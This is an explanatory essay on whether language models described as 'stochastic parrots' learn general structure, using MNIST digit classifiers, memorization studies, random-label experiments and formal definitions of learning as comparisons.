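# Whether large language models that are stochastic parrots can still learn something meaningful during training

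## How a digit classifier and a language model are trained, and what "stochastic parrot" means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since 2021, critics have called these models "stochastic parrots", meaning roughly that they recombine text by probability, without reference to meaning.

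If the critics are right about the mechanism, a language model is a statistical predictor. The small network that beginners in machine learning build to sort pictures of handwritten digits into ten classes is also one, and hardly anyone objects to saying that it *learns* to recognise digits. The question is whether a language model, whether or not it is a stochastic parrot, learns something meaningful in the same ordinary way.

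"Meaningful" has two senses here. In the first, a network learns something meaningful when it learns general structure, which is a regularity in the data that training has encoded in the parameters and that helps with cases the network never met. A digit network that responds to the closed loop at the top of a 9 has learned something meaningful in this sense, though nobody supposes that it means anything by "9". The second sense comes from linguistics, where a language pairs forms (spellings or sounds, and their order) with meanings, which are what speakers use those forms to convey or refer to. Evidence that a model has learned general structure does not by itself show that it has meaning in the linguistic sense. Someone who doubts that it has linguistic meaning can still accept that it has learned general structure.

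### One training step on a handwritten 7

MNIST, the usual teaching example, is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with a label from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and the network receives only the 784 brightness values, one per pixel. It outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1. A model like this, which assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, is called a classifier.

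The simplest version has a single layer. For each digit it holds 784 weights, one per pixel; it multiplies every weight by the matching pixel value and adds up the results to get a score for that digit. Ten digits make 7,840 weights. (Most real classifiers have further layers, and add a constant to each score, but the training step is the same in kind.) A formula called softmax then turns the ten scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into probabilities:

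$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{right}}$$

Suppose the image shows a 7, and the network gives a probability of 0.8 to 7, 0.12 to 1, 0.05 to 9 and a total of 0.03 to the other seven digits. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. If the network had given the 7 a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.693, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.605, so the loss rises steeply as the network puts more of its probability on wrong digits. An untrained network that gives every digit 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 on each image.

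Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the single-layer classifier this rate of change has a very simple form. For the weight that connects pixel $j$ to digit $k$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = (p_k - y_k)\,x_j$$

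where $x_j$ is the brightness of the pixel and $y_k$ is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. The bracket is just the error: the probability that the network gave, minus the probability that it ought to have given.

Suppose the image of the 7 has 100 fully inked pixels with value 1, the rest are 0, and the step size, or learning rate, is 0.01. The error on the digit 7 is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so each of the 100 weights from inked pixels to "7" goes up by 0.002. The matching weights to "1" go down by 0.0012 and those to "9" by 0.0005, while weights from blank pixels don't change. If the same image goes through the network again, the score for 7 is 0.2 higher and the score for 1 is 0.12 lower. The probability of 7 rises to 0.842, and the loss drops from 0.223 to 0.172.

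That completes one training step. The only information the network has been given about what a 7 looks like is that this picture is one. In practice, the computer averages the rates of change over a small batch of randomly chosen images, perhaps 64 at a time, and this random choice is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. If the network has several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work backward from the error at the last layer and calculate a correction for every weight.

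### The same step on a piece of text

Given the text "The capital of France is", a language model converts each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers that combine information from different places in the text, then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, which might hold 50,000 tokens. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the next token in the training text is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223.

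This number is the same as for the handwritten 7 because the formula is the same. The correction at the last layer is also calculated the same way, by subtracting the target probability from the predicted probability and multiplying the difference by the output of the layer below. The score of "Paris" rises, and the scores of "Lyon", "a" and the remaining tokens fall in proportion to the probability each had received. The last layer, loss and update rule of the two networks differ in little besides the number of classes. An untrained language model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, per token, while the untrained digit network has a loss of 2.303 per image.

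One difference lies in where the right answers come from. People had to label the MNIST digits. Text labels itself, since the right answer at each point is simply whatever token the writer put next. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies 999 training examples (the second token given the first, the third given the first two, and so on), and the loss for a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the average over them:

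$$L = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Text is also rarely as clear-cut as a well-drawn 7. After "The capital of France is", a writer may continue with "Paris", but also with "a" or "known for". Suppose that in the training text this opening is followed by "Paris" 80% of the time and by "a" the other 20%. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "a" 0.2 then has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives "Paris" 0.99 and "a" 0.01 does slightly better when the next word is "Paris" but far worse when it is "a", so its average loss is 0.93. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In this sense a language model is a statistical predictor, and defenders of language models have no reason to deny it.

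To produce text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. With 0.8 on "Paris", about four runs in five give "Paris". (An operator can also have the software take the likeliest token every time, and then there is no randomness in the output at all.)

### Test sets, base models and post-training

A low loss on the training examples is only weak evidence that a network can classify new ones. A lookup table that stored the training images with their labels would have zero loss on them but could not classify anyone else's handwriting. MNIST therefore has a training set of 60,000 images, which the network uses to adjust its weights, and a separate test set of 10,000 for measuring performance on new images. Good performance on the test set is called generalization. The opposite is memorization, in which the network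 stores information about particular training examples that does not help with any others.

Developers test language models the same way, by computing the loss on text they kept out of training. They often report the result as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss per token. An average loss of 0.223, for example, gives a perplexity of 1.25. Text is harder to keep out of training than images are, because popular passages are copied across the web.

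A network trained only to predict the next token of text is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may well continue with five more questions, since lists of questions are a common kind of document. To make the products that people use, developers train the base model further, on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or on problems whose answers a program can check. This stage is called post-training. Training on example responses is still next-token prediction, but on hand-picked text. When training on judgements or checked answers, developers score the model's own outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A chatbot's success is therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction teaches, unless somebody has tested the base model as well.

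### The 2021 definition

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked what risks come with ever larger language models and whether such models can be too big. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, while Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") worked on AI ethics at Google. The paper lists recent models from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. Most of the paper concerns energy use, the over-representation of dominant viewpoints in web text, and datasets too large for anyone to document.

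The parrot image expresses a further worry, that readers will mistake machine-made text for somebody's considered words. Bender and colleagues drew on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for a thought experiment about an octopus, that language models succeed only at tasks a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form. Their definition, reprinted at the head of an interview with Bender in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning". The philosopher Regina Rini had written of a "statistical parrot", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of "randomized parrots".

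Two less-quoted sentences come just before that one. According to the first, text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world", or a model of the reader's state of mind. According to the second, this is because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine has no ability to do so. Salvaggio (2026), who goes through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜*, is broadly sympathetic but notes the easy rebuttal that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve the surface of those exchanges but leave out the intent behind them. He has the most trouble with the clause about the reader, since companies now use human feedback to tune their models towards an imagined reader.

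Some of the three items on that list are easier to test than others. Whether a machine has communicative intent is largely a question for philosophers of language. Researchers can test for "any model of the world", at least if the phrase is a claim about the network as well as its text (Salvaggio reads it as a claim about the text only). They can look inside a network for a representation of the situation that a text describes and check whether the network uses it.

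### What the authors have said since

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year in 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". People have used the phrase to make several different claims. Bender gave her own account of it at length in an October 2024 interview, which she and colleagues published the following year.

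Eamon Costello suggested to her that a language model produces novel text and so does not really parrot anything. She replied that the word "stochastic" already covers this. It means random according to a probability distribution, so the system parrots things back, "but not verbatim". A new sentence from a language model therefore does not contradict the 2021 definition. In the interview, she also said she preferred the verb to the noun, because "to parrot" is to repeat without understanding, whereas actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

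Bender said that people who use "stochastic parrot" as an insult take it to mean that the model has no thoughts of its own. She agreed that it means this, but said that the phrase is "just a description" when applied to a language model. She added that it is dehumanising when applied to a person. The description does not by itself settle whether a model can learn, since the digit classifier has no thoughts of its own either and still gets better at classifying digits it has not seen.

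Her main point was that a language model gets only the form of language, because its training data are "literally sequences of letters". People reading a language they know take in form and meaning together, so they find it hard to notice that the two are different. She repeated the point in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, saying that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language in many contexts. The newspaper's own summary, that the models repeat their training data probabilistically, is cruder than hers and closer to describing playback.

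Bender also said in 2024 that a language model is always just working with what is a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". This is fair if it means that training does not directly optimize for truth. The loss has no term for truth. It rewards "Paris" because a writer wrote "Paris", and it would have rewarded "Lyon" had the text said so. But it does not follow that the output will be true only as often as a random guess. Writers mostly wrote "Paris" because it is the capital of France, so a model that matches their frequencies will be right about it far more often than random guessing would be.

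The interview also explains why the definition fits some systems better than others. Bender recalled that in late 2020, people mostly used language models as parts of larger systems. In speech transcription, for example, one component proposed several word sequences and the language model ranked them by how closely they resembled its training text. Generating text with GPT-2 and GPT-3 was a newer use, and she and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" in devoting a section to it. They had defined a language model as a system trained on string prediction, which accurately describes a base model but only partly describes a chatbot that has also had post-training on feedback and checked answers. The dispute has continued. Salvaggio notes that Bender and Mitchell both wrote updates in 2026, and Bender lists in *Media* a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, with a headline about setting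 the record straight.

Another of the 2021 authors has explained the metaphor slightly differently, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. In this version, "stochastic" refers to stochastic gradient descent, and parroting is how the model learns, by going through a text in sequence and being rewarded for predicting the next piece correctly. The author seems comfortable with the word "learned", and calls the result "learned representations". From these, the model later parrots small spans of text according to how probable they are in the context. On this account the digit classifier is stochastic too, since the same procedure trains it.

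If the pieces that a model stitches together were whole sentences, the 2021 definition would make a strong claim about copying, which one could check against the training text. If a piece can be as short as one token, any text consists of observed pieces, and the definition's meaning depends on the "probabilistic information about how they combine". The definition does not specify what form that information takes. Bender and colleagues count n-gram models, which predict the next token from stored counts of short sequences, as language models in the same sense as GPT-3. A table of counts contains information about how forms combine, and so would a network whose weights encoded the grammar of English.

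## What a small network learns from MNIST

People usually judge whether a digit network has learned by its test error, the share of new images it labels wrongly. Guessing at random among ten digits gives an error of about 90%. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports the test error of a range of methods trained on the MNIST training set.

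| Method | What it stores | Test error | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | nothing | 90% | 9,000 |
| Linear classifier (one layer) | 7,850 parameters | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours | all 60,000 training images | 5.0% | 500 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 300 units | about 240,000 parameters | 4.7% | 470 |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | about 2,600 parameters | 1.7% | 170 |
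| LeNet-5, a larger convolutional network | about 60,000 parameters | 0.95% | 95 |

In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that they used different writers for the training and test images, so a method with a low test error can read the handwriting of people whose writing it was not trained on. The lowest test error they list is 0.23%, which a committee of 35 convolutional networks reached in 2012. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers now widely consider MNIST too easy.

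The nearest-neighbour method has no training in the usual sense. It stores every training image, about 24 million pixel values. Given a new image, it measures the pixel-by-pixel difference from each stored one and copies the label of the closest (or takes a vote among the closest few). *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) calls it a paradigmatic example of a memorization algorithm. Yet it gets 95% of new digits right, because two people's 7s usually overlap more than a 7 and a 4 do. So a good test score does not by itself prove that a method has extracted general structure from its examples, since it may have stored them all and relied on a sensible measure of similarity. Nearest neighbours reached an error rate of 0.52% in 2007 with a measure that lets the images bend and stretch before the comparison, but the designers supplied the knowledge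 of which differences matter.

Storage can't explain LeNet-1's accuracy, because the network is too small to hold the training labels, let alone the images. If the labels had no relation to the images, a list of all 60,000 would take about 199,000 bits. LeNet-1's 2,600 parameters hold about 83,000 bits at 32 bits each. Yet the network makes about a third as many mistakes as the method that stores the whole training set.

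LeCun and colleagues replaced the last layer of LeNet-4, a network of intermediate size, with a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared images using the numbers calculated by the earlier layers rather than raw pixels. The error was 1.1%, the same as for the intact network and far below the 5.0% of nearest neighbours on pixels. Most of what training had achieved was therefore in the earlier layers, which turned the images into numbers that are much easier to compare.

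### What the weights contain

Anyone can look at what training has produced in the linear classifier. Its 7,850 parameters are 7,840 pixel weights and a constant for each digit. Printed as a 28-by-28 picture, the weights for one digit form a kind of template. This differs from an average of the training images because the update rule also lowers the weights of wrong answers. A pixel has a high weight for 0 if ink there favours 0 over the other digits, and a low weight if ink there counts against 0, as it does in the middle of the image. To classify an image, the algorithm lays it over each of the ten templates, adds the weights under the ink to that digit's constant, and chooses the digit with the largest sum.

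The linear classifier uses one template per digit for every way of writing it, upright or slanted, which lowers its accuracy. When LeCun and colleagues straightened the slanted digits beforehand, its error fell from 12.0% to 8.4%. The classifier also has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make the digits unreadable to people, but the classifier would train just as well. It learns which of the 784 inputs go with which digit, and this is general structure, though it differs from what a person means by the shape of a 7.

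A convolutional network is different because its designers build the arrangement of the pixels into its structure. In the first layer of LeNet-5, each unit receives only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, through 25 weights and a constant. The network applies the same 26 numbers at every position in the image, producing a map of where a particular pattern occurs. Six such maps need only 156 parameters for 122,304 connections. The next layer averages neighbouring values in each map, so the exact position of a pattern matters less, and later layers combine patterns into larger ones.

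LeCun and colleagues write that such units can extract patterns like oriented edges, endpoints and corners. They give the example of a 7, which can be identified by the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. Gradient descent sets the 25 weights of an edge detector using the errors in the final answer, so no engineer chooses them. LeCun and colleagues estimated that the trained LeNet-5 could handle digits at up to about twice the usual size or rotated by up to 30 degrees either way.

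Some of this came from the network's designers rather than the data. They decided that each unit should take input from a small patch of the image and that the same weights should apply at every position. They also drew by hand the small pictures of characters that serve as targets for LeNet-5's output layer. LeCun and colleagues say that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. Training on the examples set the values of about 60,000 parameters.

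Networks with hidden layers are usually harder to read than the linear classifier, because each hidden unit passes its weighted sum through a nonlinear function. Recent work on reading a digit network's algorithm from its weights gets round this with a design known as a bilinear layer, in which a hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the pixels. The score for digit $k$ is then a quadratic function of the image $x$, and standard linear algebra splits it into separate parts:

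$$s_k = x^\top Q_k\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be printed as a picture. An image that overlaps strongly with $v_i$ gets a higher score for the digit if $\lambda_i$ is positive and a lower one if it is negative, and the size of $\lambda_i$ determines how strong the effect is. Because the matrix $Q_k$ comes directly from the trained weights, a researcher can list the patterns that count for and against a 7 without running any images through the network.

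### Networks can also fit random labels

The argument about storage space works for LeNet-1 but not for larger networks. LeNet-5 has room to store the training labels nearly ten times over, and modern networks have far more. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that such networks can indeed store their training labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so there was no relationship between photographs and labels to learn.

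The networks also fitted the random labels. One of them, a version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images with either true or random labels. On the test images, the same design scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, which is chance, after training on random ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for both, and training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

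Random labels on MNIST carry no information about the digits, so a network that fits them can't be expected to beat the 10% accuracy of guessing on new digits. *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on MNIST with random labels largely fit them under the usual loss functions, though a different loss function can reduce this memorization.

The random-label results leave open the possibility that a network trained on true labels also stores every example, and does well on new images only by comparing them with the stored ones, as nearest neighbours does.

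Arpit and colleagues compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. In one experiment, they trained a fully connected network for a single pass through MNIST, starting from 100 different random starting points, and recorded which of 1,000 images it classified correctly. With real data, the network classified many images correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than expected by chance. If a network stored each example separately, no example should be much easier than another. Some real digits are easier because they fit patterns that many images share.

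Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training, using 1,000 digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Only a few examples had a large effect when the digits were real, while nearly all of them did when the data was random. Adding examples also lengthened training much more with noisy data than with real data, where another 7 is largely redundant once the network has trained on a few thousand. They conclude that networks "do not just memorize real data". This evidence is indirect, since "memorization" here means whatever networks do when they train on noise, but the three measurements agree.

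Even a network trained on random labels may pick up something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on CIFAR10 photographs with random labels and then trained them further on fresh photographs. The first stage often helped with the second, but it could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) compared what different networks had learned from true and random labels. It concluded that networks learn true labels in similar ways but memorise random labels in different ways.

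Researchers agree that networks with so much spare capacity generalize, but they haven't settled why. The classical explanation was that a method generalizes when it can express only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label results count against this explanation, since a method restricted to simple rules could not have fitted random labels.

### How many digits a network memorizes

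A network may of course do both, learning the common forms of each digit and storing the odd ones. To find out how much it stores, one needs a measure for single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization of a training label as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on image } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right on image } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

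If networks label an unusual 7 correctly 98% of the time when it is in their training set, and 30% of the time when only that image is left out, its memorization value is the difference, 0.68. Most of their accuracy on that image comes from having trained on its label. An ordinary 7 has a value close to 0, because the other 7s in the training set are enough for networks to label it correctly.

Feldman's measure covers more than strict memorization. Remembering the peculiar 7 will help on the test set if a similar 7 appears there. He argues that when data contain many rare types, a method has to memorize the labels of individual examples to get the best possible test score, because it can't determine in advance which rare types will appear again.

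Calculating the values directly would mean retraining many times for every image. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated them with fewer training runs. For MNIST, they trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, so about 2,800 networks saw any given image and about 1,200 did not. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate for that training image and shows which test images depend on it. The same 4,000 networks can be used for every image.

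Memorization played a much smaller role in MNIST than in the other two datasets Feldman and Zhang studied. They attribute this to the low variety of the digits and the large number of examples of each. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization value of 0.3 or more. They also searched for cases in which one memorized training example clearly raised accuracy on a particular test example. They found only 35 such pairs in MNIST, involving 33 test digits, or 0.33% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, such pairs involved 8.88% of the test set.

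Feldman's paper shows that the average memorization value equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so we can roughly estimate it for MNIST. LeNet-5's error was 0.35% on the training images and 0.95% on the test images, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. The average memorization value is therefore about 0.006, as if the network had fully memorized about 360 of the 60,000 labels and worked out the rest from the other images.

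A second check comes from private training, which limits how much a model can depend on any single example, so it can't memorize individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which a model trained this way got 98% of MNIST test digits right, compared with 99.2% for the same model trained without that limit. A digit network can therefore be nearly as accurate without memorizing individual labels.

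### The recovered test digits

All these test scores come from the same 10,000 images, which researchers have reused since the 1990s. They compare scores and keep the designs that did best, so the designs could have become tailored to this test set. If so, the published error rates would be too low.

MNIST offers an unusually good way to check. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost, along with the exact procedure for making them from the original scans. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the procedure from an old two-paragraph description and some surviving code, adjusting their version until its output matched the known training images almost pixel for pixel. They then ran it on the remaining scans to obtain 50,000 test digits that no one had used in an experiment.

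| Method, trained on MNIST | Error on the usual 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a modern convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Nearest neighbours does better here than in the 1998 comparison, and LeNet-5 is a slightly different variant. Every method does a little worse on the recovered digits, so scores on the old test set were slightly inflated. LeNet-5 gets 98.9% of the recovered digits right, compared with 99.2% of the old ones. The ranking of the methods stays almost the same, and the best model on the old test set is also the best on the new one. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing the test set does inflate scores, but that the problem is "far less severe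 than feared" and a change in the kind of data is a much greater danger.

### Shortcuts, small changes and images that are not digits

In Coloured MNIST, researchers tint the digits so that colour usually matches the label in the training images but not in the test images. Suppose the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so that shape gives the right answer 75% of the time, and colour matches the label in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A classifier that uses only colour will score 90% in training and 10% on the test, while one that uses only shape will score 75% on both. Colour gives the lower training loss, so gradient descent favours it.

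This is usually called shortcut learning. The network has learned a real regularity in the training images, but not the one its designers wanted. They can fix this by changing the data. If they remove the colour, for instance, the same network and training procedure produce a classifier that relies on shape.

Ordinary MNIST has an accidental quirk of this type. Yadav and Bottou discovered that a rounding error had left the average digit half a pixel off centre. When they trained on correctly centred digits, performance on the standard test set was substantially worse. A reader wouldn't notice half a pixel, and the network still classifies most of the digits correctly, but a few dozen more mistakes is a large increase for a method that makes only a hundred on 10,000 digits.

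Tiny changes to many pixels can mislead a classifier more if someone chooses them for that purpose. The linear classifier shows why. The network gave the handwritten 7 a probability of 0.8 of being a 7 and 0.12 of being a 1, which is odds of about 6.7 to 1 in favour of 7. Suppose that the weights for 7 and 1 differ by 0.1 at a typical pixel, and that an attacker changes 500 pixels by 0.05 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that favours 1. Each change shifts the difference between the two scores by only 0.005, but together they shift it by 2.5. That divides the odds by $e^{2.5}$, about 12, so the classifier now favours 1, although a person would still see a slightly smudged 7.

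Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples and treat them as evidence that a network's criteria differ from a person's. Arpit and colleagues counted how many images a network would classify differently after some very small change, and found far more of them for a network trained on noise than for one trained on real photographs. Learning real patterns made the network's answers more stable, though not as stable as a person's.

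A digit classifier's ten probabilities add up to 1 for any image, so it labels even a letter A or a coffee stain as a digit, possibly with high confidence. LeCun and colleagues had to deal with this in 1998 because their network was part of a system for reading bank cheques. Software that cuts a handwritten amount into separate characters makes mistakes, and a stray mark, once enlarged, can look like a genuine 1, as can half of a badly cut 4. The researchers allowed for a "rubbish" class in one version of the loss, and their system rejected images whose two best scores were too close together. The network had learned to tell digits from one another, but it needed further training to tell them from everything else.

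## What counts as learning

Whether a program has learned anything depends on how learning is defined. A nearest-neighbour program only stores its training images, yet it gets 95% of new digits right. A network fitted to random labels changes all its weights but gets no better at reading new digits. The same question applies to language models, which critics suspect of recombining stored text. Paul Scott (1983) observed in *Learning* that people rarely misunderstand one another when they use the word in conversation, but that AI researchers had found it surprisingly hard to define.

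### Improvement at a task

The definition most widely accepted in AI at the time came from Herbert Simon's *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983). Scott quotes it as "any change in a system that allows it to perform better the second time", either on the same task or on another task from the same population. A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore (2004) attributes to Simon a version in which the changes are "adaptive" and let the system work more efficiently and effectively next time.

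A program can become more efficient without becoming more effective. For example, a digit-recognition program that saves its answer for each image will respond faster when it sees the same image again, but it won't identify any more digits correctly. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich separates systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. The dispute over language models is about the second kind, so speed doesn't matter here.

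Scott had two complaints about Simon's definition. It lets in too much: a man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better next time, but nobody would say that he or the razor has learned. It also leaves things out. Scott tells his readers that he was born on a Tuesday, and they have now learned something that will probably never improve their performance at anything. (A visitor who happens to notice where the public library is has no use for the fact either, until somebody stops him to ask the way.)

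His third example is a draughts program by the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel. After training against weak opponents, the program was better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones. Improvement therefore has to be judged on a particular task.

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) makes this explicit. A program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the digit classifier, E is the 60,000 labelled images, T is labelling digits and P is the share of correct labels. Requiring the improvement to come from experience also rules out the razor blade.

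Whether a network has learned under this definition depends on the choice of task T. A network fitted to random labels improves from 10% to 100% at labelling its training images, so if that is T, it has learned as much as any network could. It has learned nothing if T is labelling new images. Simon's definition leaves the same choice open, because the improvement can be on either the same task or a different task of the same kind.

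Scott proposed that learning is "the organization of experience". A system learns when it builds a representation of its past dealings with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. This definition doesn't require the system to improve. Scott also separated knowledge that a system gets from experience from knowledge that its designers supply. The 5-by-5 patches of LeNet-5 are an example of knowledge supplied by designers.

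### Probably approximately correct

Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave the question a mathematical form. A learning method receives random examples of some unknown rule and has to produce a rule of its own. Nobody can expect it to find exactly the right one every time, so Valiant allowed two tolerances. The error tolerance, ε, is the share of new cases that the method's rule may get wrong. The failure tolerance, δ, is the probability that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the method misses even that target. The result has to be "approximately correct" (error at most ε) and this has to happen "probably" (with probability at least 1 − δ):

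$$P(\text{error on new cases} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A made-up example shows how the two interact. Suppose an image is a 1 exactly when it contains less ink than some unknown cut-off. The method finds the 1 with the most ink among its training images and uses that amount as its cut-off. It can then misclassify only images whose ink falls between its cut-off and the true one.

Some slice of 1s just below the true cut-off makes up 5% of all images. If at least one training image falls in that slice, the method's error is at most 5%. A random image misses the slice with probability 0.95, and 90 random images all miss it with probability 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 0.01. So 90 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

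Valiant also required the number of examples and the computing time to stay manageable (technically, polynomial) as the tolerances shrink and the problem grows. This rules out a lookup table that needs an example of every possible image, because a 28-by-28 image with 256 levels of grey can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms.

His definition strictly applies to a method and a family of rules, and no one has a proof of this kind for human handwriting. A single trained classifier has to be judged on a test set instead. If it gets 500 of 10,000 new images wrong, its true error rate is very probably within half a percentage point of 5%, provided that future images come from the same source.

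Valiant's guarantee holds only if all the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Kim and Kang (2024) object to this condition in *A Theory of Machine Learning*. They argue that a machine would first have to learn that its examples meet the condition, so the definition of learning relies on learning. The objection has some force if the definition is meant to explain what learning ultimately is. It has much less if the definition is used as a test, because the experimenter can shuffle a collection of images and divide it at random, so the network doesn't have to establish that the condition holds.

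Kim and Kang's definition of learning requires a machine to compute the right function reliably and to be assured that it is right. They compare lucky success to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but can't be used to tell the time. A large test set rules out lucky success. Most researchers would not require the machine to be assured that it is right, and this would be a strange requirement for a model made up of 7,850 numbers.

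### Learning as compression

Another approach measures learning by how much it shortens a description of the data. According to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation of some data is the one that minimizes the combined length of the explanation and the data described with its help.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the 60,000 MNIST training images, but only the sender has the labels. If the sender transmits the labels as they are, each one costs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and all of them cost about 199,300. Alternatively, the sender can train a linear classifier and transmit its weights. The receiver then runs it on every image and gets ten probabilities for each. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* now costs only −log₂ *p* bits, because a suitable code uses short strings for likely labels and long strings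 for unlikely ones. The handwritten 7 with a probability of 0.8 would cost 0.32 bits. The total is

$$\text{bits for the weights} + \sum_{i=1}^{60{,}000} -\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to the right label of image $i$. The sum is just the cross-entropy loss added up over the training set and converted from natural logarithms to bits. With an average loss of 0.27, which is typical for a classifier of this kind, each label costs 0.27 / 0.693 = 0.39 bits.

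| Message | Weights | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, sent raw | 0 | 199,300 | 199,300 |
| True labels, with a linear classifier | 62,800 | 23,400 | 86,200 |
| Random labels, sent raw | 0 | 199,300 | 199,300 |
| Random labels, with a linear classifier | 62,800 | about 194,000 | about 257,000 |

With the true labels, the classifier saves about 113,000 bits, more than half the message. This assumes that both sides already have the images and the program that runs the classifier, that the ten digits are about equally common, and that 8 bits per weight are enough to keep the loss at 0.27. There would still be a saving at 22 bits per weight, but not at 32.

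When the labels are random, the classifier has only accidental patterns to use. It has about 7,000 independently adjustable weights, and by a standard statistical approximation, fitting them to those patterns shortens the encoded labels by about 5,000 bits. Sending the weights takes 62,800 bits, so the whole message gets longer. Because there are far fewer short messages than long ones, any code the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, however clever, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of shortening a random set of labels by 20 bits or more.

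This test is attractive because it subtracts the bits needed for storage from the bits saved. A list of the training labels reproduces them perfectly but saves nothing. In this simple form, though, the test gives an absurd result for larger networks. The sender would need 480,000 bits to transmit LeNet-5's 60,000 parameters, before transmitting any labels. By this count, LeNet-5 has learned nothing and the linear classifier has learned something, even though the linear classifier makes about twelve times as many errors on new digits.

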